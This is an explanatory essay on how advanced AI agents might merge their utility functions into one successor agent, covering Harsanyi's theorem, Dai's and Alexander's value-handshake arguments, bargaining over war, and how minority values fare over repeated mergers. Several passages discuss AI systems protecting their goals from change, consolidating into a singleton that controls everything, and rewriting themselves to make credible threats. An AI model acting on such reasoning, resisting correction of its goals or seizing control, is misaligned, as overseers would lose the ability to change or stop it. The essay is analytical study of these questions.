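# Repeated merging of utility functions and the long-run diversity of values

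## What it means to merge two utility functions

In a merger of utility functions, two or more agents agree to hand everything they control to one new agent, which they build to pursue a weighted mix of their goals. The original agents are called the parents, and the new one is called the merged agent. Most of the discussion concerns advanced AI systems, because a program might be able to prove to another program what its goals are, or rewrite them, in a way that people and companies cannot. The mathematics is older and comes from welfare economics.

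In *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) began with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing deals because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, which are the costs of getting managers and staff to serve the owners' interests. Two AIs face the same choice, and Dai thought that merging would suit them much better. They would create a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and assets to it. Each parent would need to check the new AI's goal only once, during construction. Such a deal is usually called a value handshake when powerful agents make it instead of fighting and the weights reflect their relative strength (*value handshakes*, a reference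 entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI).

A merged agent has goals and resources like any other agent, so it can merge again. A long enough series of mergers could determine what a whole civilisation pursues.

### Utility, and why its scale is arbitrary

A utility function is a numerical scale of how much an agent values each possible outcome. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give the example of someone who likes bananas most, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. The banana has a utility of 1 and the coconut 0. The strawberry's utility is the chance of getting a banana rather than a coconut that would make the gamble worth as much to this person as a strawberry. If that gamble is fifty-fifty, the strawberry's utility is 0.5. If it offers a 20% chance of a banana and an 80% chance of a coconut, the strawberry's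 utility is 0.2.

The scale is built out of gambles so that it can rank gambles. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the strawberry scores 0.5 and an apple 0.3, an even chance of one or the other has an expected utility of 0.4, so this person would be just as happy with a 40% chance of a banana and a 60% chance of a coconut. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy four consistency conditions will choose as if it were maximising expected utility on a scale of this kind.

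But the scores of the two end points are arbitrary. If the coconut scores 5 and the banana 15, the strawberry moves to 10, the apple to 8, and the gamble between them to 9. Every ranking stays the same, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer.

This freedom is harmless for a single agent, but it becomes a problem when we add two agents' utilities together. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that the addition makes no sense unless both sets of numbers are in the same units. Suppose one agent scores option A at 1 and option B at 0, while another scores A at 0 and B at 0.8. A has the higher total, 1 to 0.8. Doubling the second agent's numbers doesn't change its preferences, but B then has the higher total, 1.6 to 1. A common remedy is to score each agent's worst available outcome 0 and its best 1, but this is only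 a convention, and other conventions can give different answers.

### The weighted sum and Harsanyi's theorem

With both scales fixed, the merged agent's goal takes a simple form:

U = w1·U1 + w2·U2

The merged utility function is the weighted sum U = w1U1 + w2U2, where U1 and U2 are the parents' utility functions and the weights w1 and w2 are non-negative and add up to one. The merged agent chooses the option with the highest expected value of U. Doubling U1 and halving its multiplier leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so a weight of 0.6 has no meaning until the scales of U1 and U2 are specified.

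The reason to use a sum, rather than a product or a rule that always helps whichever parent is behind, is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which asks how a person should judge the welfare of a society. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) applies the theorem to two parties, perhaps companies or states, who build one machine to act for both. The parties have to agree on a policy, a complete plan for what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. They will want one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. In this setting, the theorem says that if the parties share the same probabilities, every Pareto optimal policy maximises the expected value of w1·U1 + w2·U2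 for some fixed pair of weights. Any policy that maximises this sum is also Pareto optimal as long as both weights are above zero, because an improvement for one party at no loss to the other would raise the sum.

Critch's cake example shows why. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either give the whole cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each assigns a utility of 30 to getting the whole cake, 20 to getting half and 0 to getting none. To simplify Critch's version, suppose they agree about all the facts. On a graph with Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, the three plans are the points (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30). The robot can also pick between plans at random, so the achievable points fill the triangle with these three corners.

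A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The Pareto optimal plans lie along the set's outer edge, on the side where both utilities are high. Tossing a coin for the entire cake is not Pareto optimal, because it is worth 15 to each person and cutting the cake is worth 20 to each. Because the set is convex, a ruler can touch any point on that edge with the entire set on one side. The ruler's tilt corresponds to a pair of weights. All points along the ruler have the same weighted sum and all points behind it have a lower one, so the plan where the ruler touches the edge maximises the sum for those weights. Without the random choices, the edge could have dents, and a plan at the bottom of a dent would not maximise the weighted sum for any pair of weights.

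In the cake example, the robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, cuts the cake in half if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds. Lowering her weight from 0.4 to 0.3 therefore reduces her share from half the cake to nothing.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also derive the sum without geometry, by comparing two lotteries. In the first, a fair coin decides whether both parents get what they want or neither does. In the second, the coin decides which of the two gets what they want. Each parent has a fifty-fifty chance in either lottery and so is indifferent between them, and a merged agent that goes only by its parents' preferences should be indifferent too. If satisfying neither parent has value zero, then half the value of satisfying both equals half the value of satisfying only the first plus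 half the value of satisfying only the second. The value of satisfying both is therefore the sum of the two separate values.

An uncomfortable consequence of this argument is that the merged agent does not mind that one parent is certain to lose in the second lottery, because it does not value sharing for its own sake. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers reject the step, or the conditions of expected utility behind it, when the theorem serves as a foundation for ethics. The objection is weaker against a merger, because two parties who each care only about their own expected utility have no reason to give up any of it for fairness between them.

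How much the theorem protects a parent depends on which condition the merged agent meets, as Pivato sets out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the merged agent only has to be indifferent whenever all its parents are, its goal is still a weighted sum, but some weights may be negative, so that it works against a parent. If it must also find an option at least as good whenever every parent does, negative weights are ruled out. If it must prefer any option that makes some parent better off and none worse off, every weight must be positive, though it can be arbitrarily small. For the weights to be unique, each parent must also care about something that leaves the others indifferent. If two parents had identical goals, for example, their combined weight could be divided between them in any way without changing the merged agent's behavior.

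### What the theorem leaves open

Pareto optimality does not determine what the weights should be. Critch observes that a machine that serves the first player and ignores the second is also Pareto optimal, but two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. In practice, the weights would have to come from something else, such as the parties' bargaining strength.

A single pair of weights may also fail to represent what the parents would have agreed to, an objection raised in the comments on *a fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post about results of this kind. A rule for making joint decisions can pick a Pareto optimal option every time and still match no single pair of weights, because the weights that reproduce its choices may change with the options on offer. Suppose Alice and Bob want equal expected utility in everything. For the cake, any weight for Alice between one third and two thirds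 works. Now suppose a project can give Alice 40 or Bob 10, but not both. Equality requires a lottery in which Alice wins 20% of the time, which is worth 8 to each of them. The merged agent would accept that lottery only if Alice's weight were 0.2, but at that weight she would have lost the cake.

One reply in the same discussion is that the parents should assign probabilities to all the choices the merged agent might face and judge whole plans by their expected results. The theorem then applies again, and some fixed pair of weights is enough. That seems right, but the weights then depend on the parents' forecasts. In situations nobody foresaw, an agent using those weights may do things its parents would never have accepted if they had bargained again.

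The proviso about shared probabilities also matters. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) show in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that when the parties start with different beliefs, the weights should shift as observations come in.

### One decider or one value

Dai concluded that because merging is easy, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. He added that minds that can only modify themselves, and need a trusted third party to enforce the deal, might get stuck when only two groups are left, because there is no third party.

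The term singleton comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the main features of its domain. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. But many singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

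A single agent could decide everything and still serve many values. A democratic world republic could be a singleton on Bostrom's definition and contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own ends. The singleton that Dai had in mind would serve a weighted average of everything its parents wanted. Conversely, a thousand independent civilisations might all want the same thing, which would leave no single ruler and no variety. Bostrom also counts as a singleton the case where all advanced cultures come to share the same fundamental values, which blurs the distinction a little. It is clearer to use "singleton" only for single control and "homogenization" for a loss of variety in the values that are served. Homogenization can happen even when a merged goal lists several values, as in the example where Alice's weight is 0.3.

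A separate question is how long a merged goal would last. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that agents normally have a reason to protect their present final goals, which he calls goal-content integrity. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will probably get more of them if it still wants paperclips tomorrow, so it has a reason to prevent that goal from changing. The argument covers only final goals; plans and subgoals should change as the agent learns.

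The reasoning that leads an agent to protect its goal can also lead it to merge, even though merging replaces that goal with a mixture. A parent agrees to merge when it expects the merged agent to serve the parent's current goal better than the parent could alone. Bostrom allows for such cases, and notes that agents able to change their goals openly could use that ability to enforce deals. After the merger, the new agent has the usual reason to protect its own goal, which is now the weighted sum.

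The strength of that reason is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that dropping the goal would be irrational. They argue that once an agent has abandoned a goal, it cannot be at fault for failing to pursue it, because the goal is no longer its own. If they are right, goal-content integrity describes what most agents would find useful, and a merged agent could lose its goals without making a mistake in reasoning.

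Repeated merging therefore raises three questions. Does it continue until a single agent controls everything, or does it stop with several left? Does a merged agent keep the goals it was given, or do they change as it learns, waits and merges again? And does a value that entered with a small weight continue to receive any resources?

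## Two expanding agents that merge instead of fighting

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Hour I First Believed* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) gives a simple example of a value handshake. Humans have built an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy have built one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. Both spread outward until they meet. They agree that in a war the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack AI a 40% chance. Instead of fighting, they both rewrite themselves into the same new agent, which pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

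The post appeared on April Fools' Day and ends with a half-joking argument for the existence of God, but the handshake doesn't depend on that argument.

### Why the two AIs would rather not fight

Alexander gives five reasons against war. Either AI might lose everything. War uses up resources that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be so weak afterward that a third party could conquer it. The loser might do something terrible as it loses, such as setting off vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy the universe. Finally, two superintelligences could probably predict how the war would end, so there would be little point in fighting it.

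The danger of losing everything is a reason to avoid war only for an agent that dislikes risk. An agent that cares only about the expected number of paperclips is indifferent between a 60% chance of the whole universe and a certain 60% of it. The waste, the third party and the loser's revenge give any agent a reason to avoid war. The AIs can't predict the result perfectly in this example, because then the odds would be 100 to 0. For the odds to be 60 to 40, both AIs must be equally uncertain about the result.

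The costs of fighting alone are enough to make a deal possible. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) considers two states, A and B, in a dispute over something they can divide. Let p be A's chance of winning a war, and let cA and cB be each side's costs of war, as fractions of the total value at stake. If neither side likes risk for its own sake, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both therefore prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. In Fearon's illustration, two people can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

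Suppose that each AI would lose a tenth of the value of the universe by going to war. Any deal that gives the paperclip AI between 50% and 70% is then better for both than war. Both a 60–40 deal and a 52–48 deal fall in this range, so the odds of victory only narrow down the weights, and the AIs still have to bargain over the rest. Slate Star Codex says only that the weights would follow the parents' strength, their chance of victory "or whatever". Even if the paperclip AI were certain to win, the thumbtack AI could demand up to 10%, because the winner would lose that much by fighting.

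### Why they would rather merge than divide the territory

The AIs could also avoid war by signing a treaty that gives each of them half the universe. Alexander thinks a merger would be better for two reasons. Some resources may be better for making paperclips and others for making thumbtacks, and a merged agent could put each to its best use without trade. A merged agent could also present a united front to a third party.

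To see how much the first reason could matter, suppose the universe contains 100 units of wire and 100 units of sheet metal. A unit of wire makes 10 paperclips or 2 thumbtacks. A unit of sheet metal makes 2 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. An AI that controlled everything could make 1,200 of its favourite item, so the two utility scales match if each AI's utility is the number of its favourite items made.

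| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI takes half of both metals | 600 | 600 |
| The paperclip AI takes 60% of both metals, the thumbtack AI 40% | 720 | 480 |
| War at 60–40 odds: expected result before any costs | 720 | 480 |
| Merged agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Merged agent that must make three paperclips for every two thumbtacks | 1,059 | 706 |

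If the two AIs split each metal equally, the paperclip AI makes 500 paperclips from its wire and 100 from its sheet metal. The merged agent gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4, so a unit of wire is worth 6 as paperclips and 0.8 as thumbtacks, while a unit of sheet metal is worth 1.2 as paperclips and 4 as thumbtacks. It therefore makes paperclips from all the wire and thumbtacks from all the sheet metal, which gives each parent two thirds more than an equal split would.

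The weights are unequal, but the merged agent makes equal numbers of the two products, as it would for any paperclip weight between one sixth and five sixths. A "60–40 mix" could describe either the weights or the output. If it describes the weights, the stronger AI gets nothing extra for its strength in this example. If it describes the output, which is closer to Alexander's wording, the merged agent has to make paperclips from about 29 units of sheet metal. This yields 59 more paperclips and 294 fewer thumbtacks. Both versions give each parent more than war or a 60–40 division of the metals would.

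The distinction matters even more if the resources are all alike. Suppose that every unit of either metal could make 10 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. The agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would then make 2,000 paperclips and no thumbtacks, because each paperclip adds more to its total. The thumbtack AI would not agree to this without further protection, such as a fixed ratio of outputs. With a fixed 60–40 ratio, the merged agent would make 1,200 paperclips and 800 thumbtacks. But the AIs could make the same amounts separately by dividing the metal 60–40, so pooling brings a gain only when the resources differ.

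Even then, trade could bring the same gain. After an equal division, the paperclip AI could swap its 50 units of sheet metal for the other AI's 50 units of wire, and each would make 1,000 items. A merger is better only if some of that gain would be lost in the swap.

Merging also gives two AIs a united front, which trade can't provide. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, describe three equally strong countries, any two of which could easily defeat the third. Under any agreement, at least one country receives a third or more of the resources, and the other two could gain by attacking it and sharing what it has. If two of them form an alliance, the third could break it up by offering one ally a better deal. Two AIs that have merged into one can't be separated in this way.

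### Dai's argument that merging is cheaper than trading

Ten years before Alexander's post, Dai compared the costs of trading with the costs of merging. If haggling, enforcement and missed deals used up a twentieth of the output in the metals example, each AI would end up with 950 items instead of 1,000, and the losses would continue for as long as they traded. Companies that merge to avoid such costs take on agency costs instead, which is presumably one reason they don't all merge into one.

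Dai thought one check during construction would be enough, because an AI built to maximise the weighted average of its parents' utility functions has no other interests. Dai also expected this check to be much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running. An existing AI could prepare long before the meeting to display a harmless program while running a different one, whereas both parents can watch a new machine being built from the beginning. Dai was already thinking about how to prove what program one runs, as the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a post called "prove your source code" on the same mailing list two days earlier.

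If merging is more efficient than trading for any two AIs, it should also be more efficient for a merged AI and the next one it meets, and repeated merging leads to Dai's singleton. This conclusion was tentative, and the post compares types of inefficiency without estimating their size.

Dai also considered an objection to treating intelligent beings as maximisers, which is that some of their goals, such as answering philosophical questions, may not fit that description. Dai suggested that an agent might satisfy those goals first, after which its remaining goals would fit. If so, the parents might have to answer their philosophical questions before merging.

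#### Handing over the assets

After the parents check the new AI, they still have to give it everything they own. If the paperclip AI hands over its fleet and the thumbtack AI keeps its own, the thumbtack AI might be able to seize everything.

The parents could remove much of this danger by programming the new AI to pursue the joint goal only after both have transferred their assets to it. If only one has done so, the new AI acts exactly as that parent would have acted alone. Neither parent then loses by going first or gains by holding back. This assumes that the transfer itself doesn't leave a parent temporarily vulnerable, and that each parent can tell whether the other has secretly kept anything back.

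The agents could also transfer the assets in stages. Jackson and Morelli note that one state can sometimes avoid war by making a series of payments to another, at a rate that makes waiting for the next payment more attractive than attacking. Whether this works depends on how patient the two sides are, how unequal they are and how much an attack would cost.

#### The missing third party

Minds that can only modify themselves need a third party to confirm that each has adopted the combined utility function, which is why Dai expected that the process might stop at two blocs. The problem could arise earlier, when three blocs remain and one referees a merger between the other two. That merger would leave the referee with a single, stronger neighbour, so it has a reason to refuse or cheat. Building a referee together would not help the last two blocs much, because they would have to verify that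 it was honest, and if they could build and verify a new mind, they could simply build the merged agent. Whether the process ends with one agent or two therefore depends on whether the last two blocs can build a successor that both can check.

### What every merger in a chain would need

Merging a hundred agents into one, two at a time, takes 99 mergers. If each merger had a 99% chance of success and every failure were permanent, the chance of completing all 99 would be about 37%. These numbers are only an illustration, since agents could try again after a failure, but a good argument that one merger will succeed may not be enough to show that a long chain will. At least four conditions have to hold for each merger.

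The parents must roughly agree on who would win a war. In Fearon's $100 example, if both people are sure of winning, each expects fighting to be worth $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. More generally, no division will work if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100% and the excess is larger than the combined costs of war.

When pooling resources produces gains, two AIs can disagree more about who would win a war and still prefer to merge. In the metals example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merger gives each AI 1,000 items out of a possible 1,200. Even if each believed it had an 80% chance of winning, both would prefer the merger to a war that used up and destroyed nothing.

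Superintelligences could disagree about the odds of winning a war because they may have different information, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Fearon, drawing on work by Harsanyi, accepts that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. Jackson and Morelli give the example of a country A whose rival B thinks it is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong A would win a war three quarters of the time, and a weak A one quarter of the time. To be sure of peace, B must offer enough to satisfy a strong A, and a weak A would accept the same offer. If each side would lose 5% of the resources by fighting, this offer leaves B with 30%, when it could expect 45% from war.

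The bluff stops working if a strong A can prove its strength. B can then offer three quarters to an A that supplies the proof and one quarter to an A that doesn't. AIs might be able to prove their strength by letting each other inspect their programs and weapons. However, some advantages disappear when the other side learns of them. If the thumbtack AI has found a flaw in its rival's defences, proving this may give the rival a chance to fix it.

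Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a highly capable AI might have a reason to alter its own utility function so that it can cooperate, make promises, threaten or resist blackmail more effectively. Other agents would need to observe at least part of the function to believe its promises and threats, and the openness that makes a merger possible would also let them do this. For example, a thumbtack AI could visibly rewrite itself to prefer mutual destruction to any merger that gives thumbtacks a weight below 0.5. If the paperclip AI had done the same for paperclips with 0.6, the two would be unable to merge, even though both would have gained from a deal before the changes.

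**Goals that can be mixed.** Fearon's result assumes that the parties can divide what they are fighting over. He thinks indivisible stakes are rarely a serious obstacle for states, because states can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. An AI with one simple goal is harder to compensate, since a paperclip maximiser has no use for anything that doesn't lead to more paperclips. Two agents with all-or-nothing goals would need some other arrangement, such as a lottery.

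The parents must be able to verify the new agent and get through the transfer safely. Jackson and Morelli think the inability to make binding commitments is probably the most common reason bargaining fails. Their example is the Munich Agreement of 1938, which Hitler broke by invading Czechoslovakia. A completed merger solves this problem unusually well, because neither parent remains as a separate agent that could break the deal.

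But the two AIs may fight before they can merge. If striking first brings a large advantage, each may attack because it expects the other to do so. If one AI is growing faster, it may want to delay the merger until it can demand a larger weight, and the slower one may want to fight before that happens. A weight based on expected future strength would remove the motives to delay and to fight early, as long as the two AIs agreed on the forecast.

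Two agents will merge only if each expects the merger to serve its current goals better than staying separate. This condition is easy to meet when the alternative is a destructive war. It is less clear that it holds for two agents that can't do each other much harm, have similar resources and can trade easily. They would gain little from merging, and even a small risk of error in building the new agent could outweigh that gain. The argument also depends on both agents having utility functions to merge.

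Alexander extends the idea much further than Dai. In his Slate Star Codex post, superintelligences in different universes predict one another's choices and join a common pact without communicating, because each always does better by joining. They become, in effect, a single agent. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of critical notes on the post, objects that two superintelligences might make a pact only with each other. It adds that agents that start with different decision rules may still have different rules after repeatedly improving themselves, so some might never join. Alexander's conclusion requires that every agent gains by joining, but he asserts this without showing that it holds for every possible agent.

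If the handshake fails and one AI conquers the other, a single agent remains, just as it would after a merger. A merged agent wants both paperclips and thumbtacks, so the universe may contain both, whereas a conqueror wants and makes only its own product. If every dispute ends in conquest, the number of agents falls to one without any handshake. It stays above one only where rivals can neither merge nor defeat each other.

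Dai's argument mainly addresses whether repeated merging ends with one agent, rather than the other two questions about it. The process does end with one agent if all four conditions keep holding. Dai assumes that the singleton will keep maximising the weighted average its parents chose, but does not argue separately that this goal would survive learning, waiting or further mergers. Dai also does not ask what a parent with a small weight would receive. In the metals example, a weight of 0.4 can bring the thumbtack AI 1,000 thumbtacks or none, depending on what the metals are good for.

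## A small weight carried through ten mergers

A weight much smaller than the thumbtack AI's 0.4 seems even more likely to be lost, especially over a long series of mergers. Suppose an agent controls 1 unit of resources and gives a weight of 0.05 to one value, M, and 0.95 to another, L. It merges with a partner that also controls 1 unit and cares only about a new value. The merged agent then merges with a partner that has 2 units and cares only about another new value, and so on, with each partner as large as the agent it joins. After ten mergers, the agent controls 1,024 units and serves twelve values.

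If each parent's weight equals its share of the resources, every merger halves the weight of everything already in the pool. After ten mergers, M's weight has fallen from 0.05 to 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The pool has also grown 1,024-fold, so this small weight doesn't necessarily mean that M receives almost nothing. How much M receives depends on how quickly the other values run out of good uses for more resources.

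The figures below are an illustration, not a published result. They are based on the assumptions that a unit of resources is equally productive for every value, that all twelve utility functions have the same form, and that the weights stay fixed after each merger. The last assumption may not hold if the partners disagree about the facts or differ in patience.

### Weights equal to resource shares

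Let x be the amount of resources spent on a value. If utility is linear, so that u(x) = x, the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first, and the agent spends everything on the value with the largest weight, which is L at the start. After the first merger, L has a weight of 0.475 and the partner's value has 0.5, so the agent spends both units on the partner's value. After each later merger, the newest partner's value also has a weight of 0.5 and receives everything, so M gets nothing at any stage.

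Most of the things people care about have diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A merged agent with such a goal moves resources from one value to another as long as the last bit is worth more, after weighting, in its new place. It stops when the last bit is worth the same everywhere. For a convenient family of utility functions, the worth of a little more is proportional to x^(−γ), where γ (gamma) measures how fast returns diminish. The square root of x has a γ of 1/2, the logarithm of x has 1, and −1/x has 2. Setting w·x^(−γ) equal for all the values gives the general rule:

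x is proportional to w^(1/γ)

With logarithmic utility, the exponent is 1, and resources are divided in proportion to the weights. M's weight falls by a factor of 1,024 while the pool grows by the same factor, so M keeps 0.05 units throughout.

With square-root utility, the exponent is 2, so each utility function receives resources in proportion to the square of its weight. M starts with 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²), or about 0.0028 units. After ten mergers, the weights are in the ratio 0.05 : 0.95 : 1 : 2 : 4, and so on up to 512. Their squares add up to about 349,526, so M receives about 0.000007 units out of 1,024.

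When utility is −1/x, so that a shortage is terrible and abundance adds little, each share of resources is proportional to the square root of its weight. M starts with about 0.19 units and ends with about 3.0.

| Utility of x units | γ | M at the start | After ten mergers, weights equal to resource shares | After ten mergers, no parent ends with less than it brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
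| √x | 1/2 | 0.0028 | 0.000007 | 0.0028 |
| log x | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −1/x | 2 | 0.19 | 3.0 | 0.19 |

The same final weight of 0.00005 can therefore leave M with nothing, the same amount as before, or sixteen times as much, so a fall in relative weight is not evidence that the absolute amount has fallen.

### When no parent accepts a loss

Most of these mergers would never take place, because one side would lose by merging. With −1/x utility, the tenth partner brings 512 units, but only about 305 are spent on its value. With square-root utility, 768 units are spent on its value, and the older values in the pool drop from 512 units to 256. When weights equal resource shares, only logarithmic utility gives every parent exactly what it brought.

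Suppose instead that each parent insists on ending with at least the resources it brought, and that pooling creates no gains. The tenth partner must then get at least 512 units, and the existing pool must keep at least 512. Since there are only 1,024 units, each gets exactly 512. The pool divides its share just as it did before, because the merger multiplies the weights of everything inside the pool by the same number, which doesn't change their ratios. The same reasoning applies to every earlier merger, so M's holding stays the same throughout.

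Under the general rule, each value's weight in such a deal must be proportional to x^γ, where x is the holding the value is meant to keep, so the weights generally differ from the resource shares. With square-root utility, M's final weight is about 0.0007, fourteen times its resource-share weight. With −1/x, it is about one ten-millionth, yet M still holds 0.19 units. Anyone who looked only at the weights would badly misjudge both cases.

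Since later mergers preserve whatever M has, the bargain that first brought M into the pool matters most. Suppose M's original parent contributed 0.05 units to the starting agent and accepted a weight of 0.05 as its fair share. With square-root utility, it lost about 94% of its holding in that merger. It should have asked for a weight of about 0.19 to keep its 0.05 units.

The protection also belongs to the pool as a whole. M's original parent no longer exists and cannot veto later deals, so the pool can agree to drop M if its other values gain enough. Suppose the first partner dislikes M and offers a payment to have it dropped. With square-root utility, the starting agent would accept any payment above 0.0028 units, or about 0.3% of its resources. With logarithmic utility, a payment of about 0.21 units would persuade the agent to cut M's holding by 99%, but no payment would persuade it to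 leave M with nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Threats can remove the protection entirely, because they lower what the pool would have if it refused the deal. If every partner could use threats to extract a tenth of the pool's resources, M's holding would shrink by a tenth at each merger, from 0.05 units to about 0.017 after ten mergers in the logarithmic case. Gains from pooling would instead increase M's holding, to about 0.13 units if each merger left the pool's existing values with 10% more than they brought.

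### Majorities that can be satisfied

A minority value does far better if the larger values are satiable, meaning that beyond some point more resources are worth nothing to them. Suppose that each of the other eleven values has linear utility up to 10 units and gains nothing from more. M gets nothing for the first six mergers, because the larger values absorb the entire pool. After the seventh, the pool has 128 units and the other values can use only 80 of them, so M gets 48. After the tenth, M gets 914 of the 1,024 units despite a weight of 0.00005, and the other values are no worse off.

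*The value of moral diversity*, from the research organisation Forethought, builds a model around this possibility. It asks how many different people should hold power after a rapid advance in AI if the future is to go as well as possible. In the model, most powerholders are "easygoers", who might want a pleasant life for humans in the Milky Way and care little about anything farther away. A few are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. A few others are "rivals", who also want vast resources but for an incompatible purpose, such as leaving space untouched. The three groups bid for space resources in an auction. The easygoers bid up prices nearby, but distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide those galaxies between them.

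If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources on average, the bodhisattvas get a share of B/(R + B). The number of easygoers doesn't affect this share, but it is zero if no powerholder is a bodhisattva. In Forethought's example, one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another one in 10,000 is a rival. By the model's formula, the bodhisattvas' expected share is then about 9% with 1,000 powerholders, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with 100,000. Adding more powerholders after that makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average.

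The estimate of how rare bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million, and is a product of guesses about commitment, reflection and starting intuitions. If rivals are about as rare, the benefit of adding powerholders levels off somewhere between 100,000 and a million of them. Forethought says these numbers are very sensitive to its guesses. They also depend on easygoers staying easygoing, and Forethought acknowledges that people might come to want more resources once they had satisfied their present preferences, or once technology let them benefit personally from enormous resources. If more than a tenth of powerholders were rivals, a few bodhisattvas would add little.

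The model suggests that when utility functions merge repeatedly, the number of separate values that enter the process may matter more than their weights. Even a value with a tiny weight may get a great deal if it is one of the few for which distant galaxies are useful, but a value that no parent holds gets nothing from any merger.

### Resources that suit only the minority

M can also gain from resources that are especially useful for it. With linear utility, a merged agent gives each resource to the value for which weight times productivity is highest. At the start, M gets a resource if it is more than 19 times as productive for M as for L. If weights equal resource shares, ten mergers raise this threshold to 10,240, because the last partner has a weight of 0.5 and M has 0.05/1024. By then, a modest advantage like the one sheet metal gave thumbtacks would gain M nothing. But if a resource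 is useless to the other values, M gets all of it at any positive weight.

### Goods that several values share

Some partners may also care slightly about M. If every partner gave M a weight of 0.05 and gave the other 0.95 to its own new value, M's weight would stay at 0.05 through all ten mergers. With logarithmic utility, M would end with 51.2 units instead of 0.05 units.

Forethought studies a case in which everyone cares a little about the same good and much more about something private. Each person's utility is x + m·y, where x is spending on their private good, y is everyone's total spending on the shared good, and m is a small multiplier. Nobody with an m below 1 would fund the shared good alone. But if N people each contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and gains N·m, so they all benefit once N exceeds 1/m. If people value the shared good at a thousandth of their private goods, the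 deal needs more than a thousand participants.

Forethought thinks multipliers between one and one in a million are plausible and treats each order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. On that assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders makes about as many additional shared goods possible as the last, up to about a million people. The trades also require a way for huge numbers of people to make and keep a joint agreement. A merger would provide one, because a single agent has no separate parties who could free-ride.

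The merged agent would choose the shared good only if m is larger than the largest weight. A unit spent on the shared good is worth m, because all the weights add up to one, while a unit spent on a private good is worth the weight of the value it serves. With twelve equal weights, m would have to exceed one twelfth. After the ten mergers with weights equal to resource shares, the last partner has half the total weight, so m would have to exceed 0.5.

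### Opposition from a larger value

So far, the other partners have been indifferent to M's product. If one of them dislikes it even slightly, that can be enough to stop the merged agent from making it. Suppose utility is linear and the tenth partner dislikes each unit of M's product one ten-thousandth as much as it likes a unit of its own. With a weight of 0.5, this dislike counts as a loss of 0.00005 per unit, slightly more than M's gain of 0.000049. The merged agent would then refuse to make M's product even from materials that have no other use.

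Forethought considers a more extreme opponent, a "destroyer", who would wreck most of the value in the universe if able to. It guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million powerholders is a destroyer. If a single destroyer could succeed alone, adding powerholders would stop being worthwhile at about 10,000, because each newcomer would be more likely to ruin a good outcome than to improve a bad one. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage. If every powerholder joined a merger, a destroyer's values would have only a small weight in the merged goal, although the destroyer could first threaten destruction to demand a larger weight.

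Diversity also affects what people come to value. A dictator surrounded by flatterers may never hear a serious objection, and Forethought expects most of the benefit of disagreement to come from having tens or hundreds of powerholders instead of one. Rare values may also contain insights that others would adopt if someone developed them properly, which could justify having up to about 10,000 powerholders. Merging early might lose this benefit, since the parents would stop arguing once they had handed everything over.

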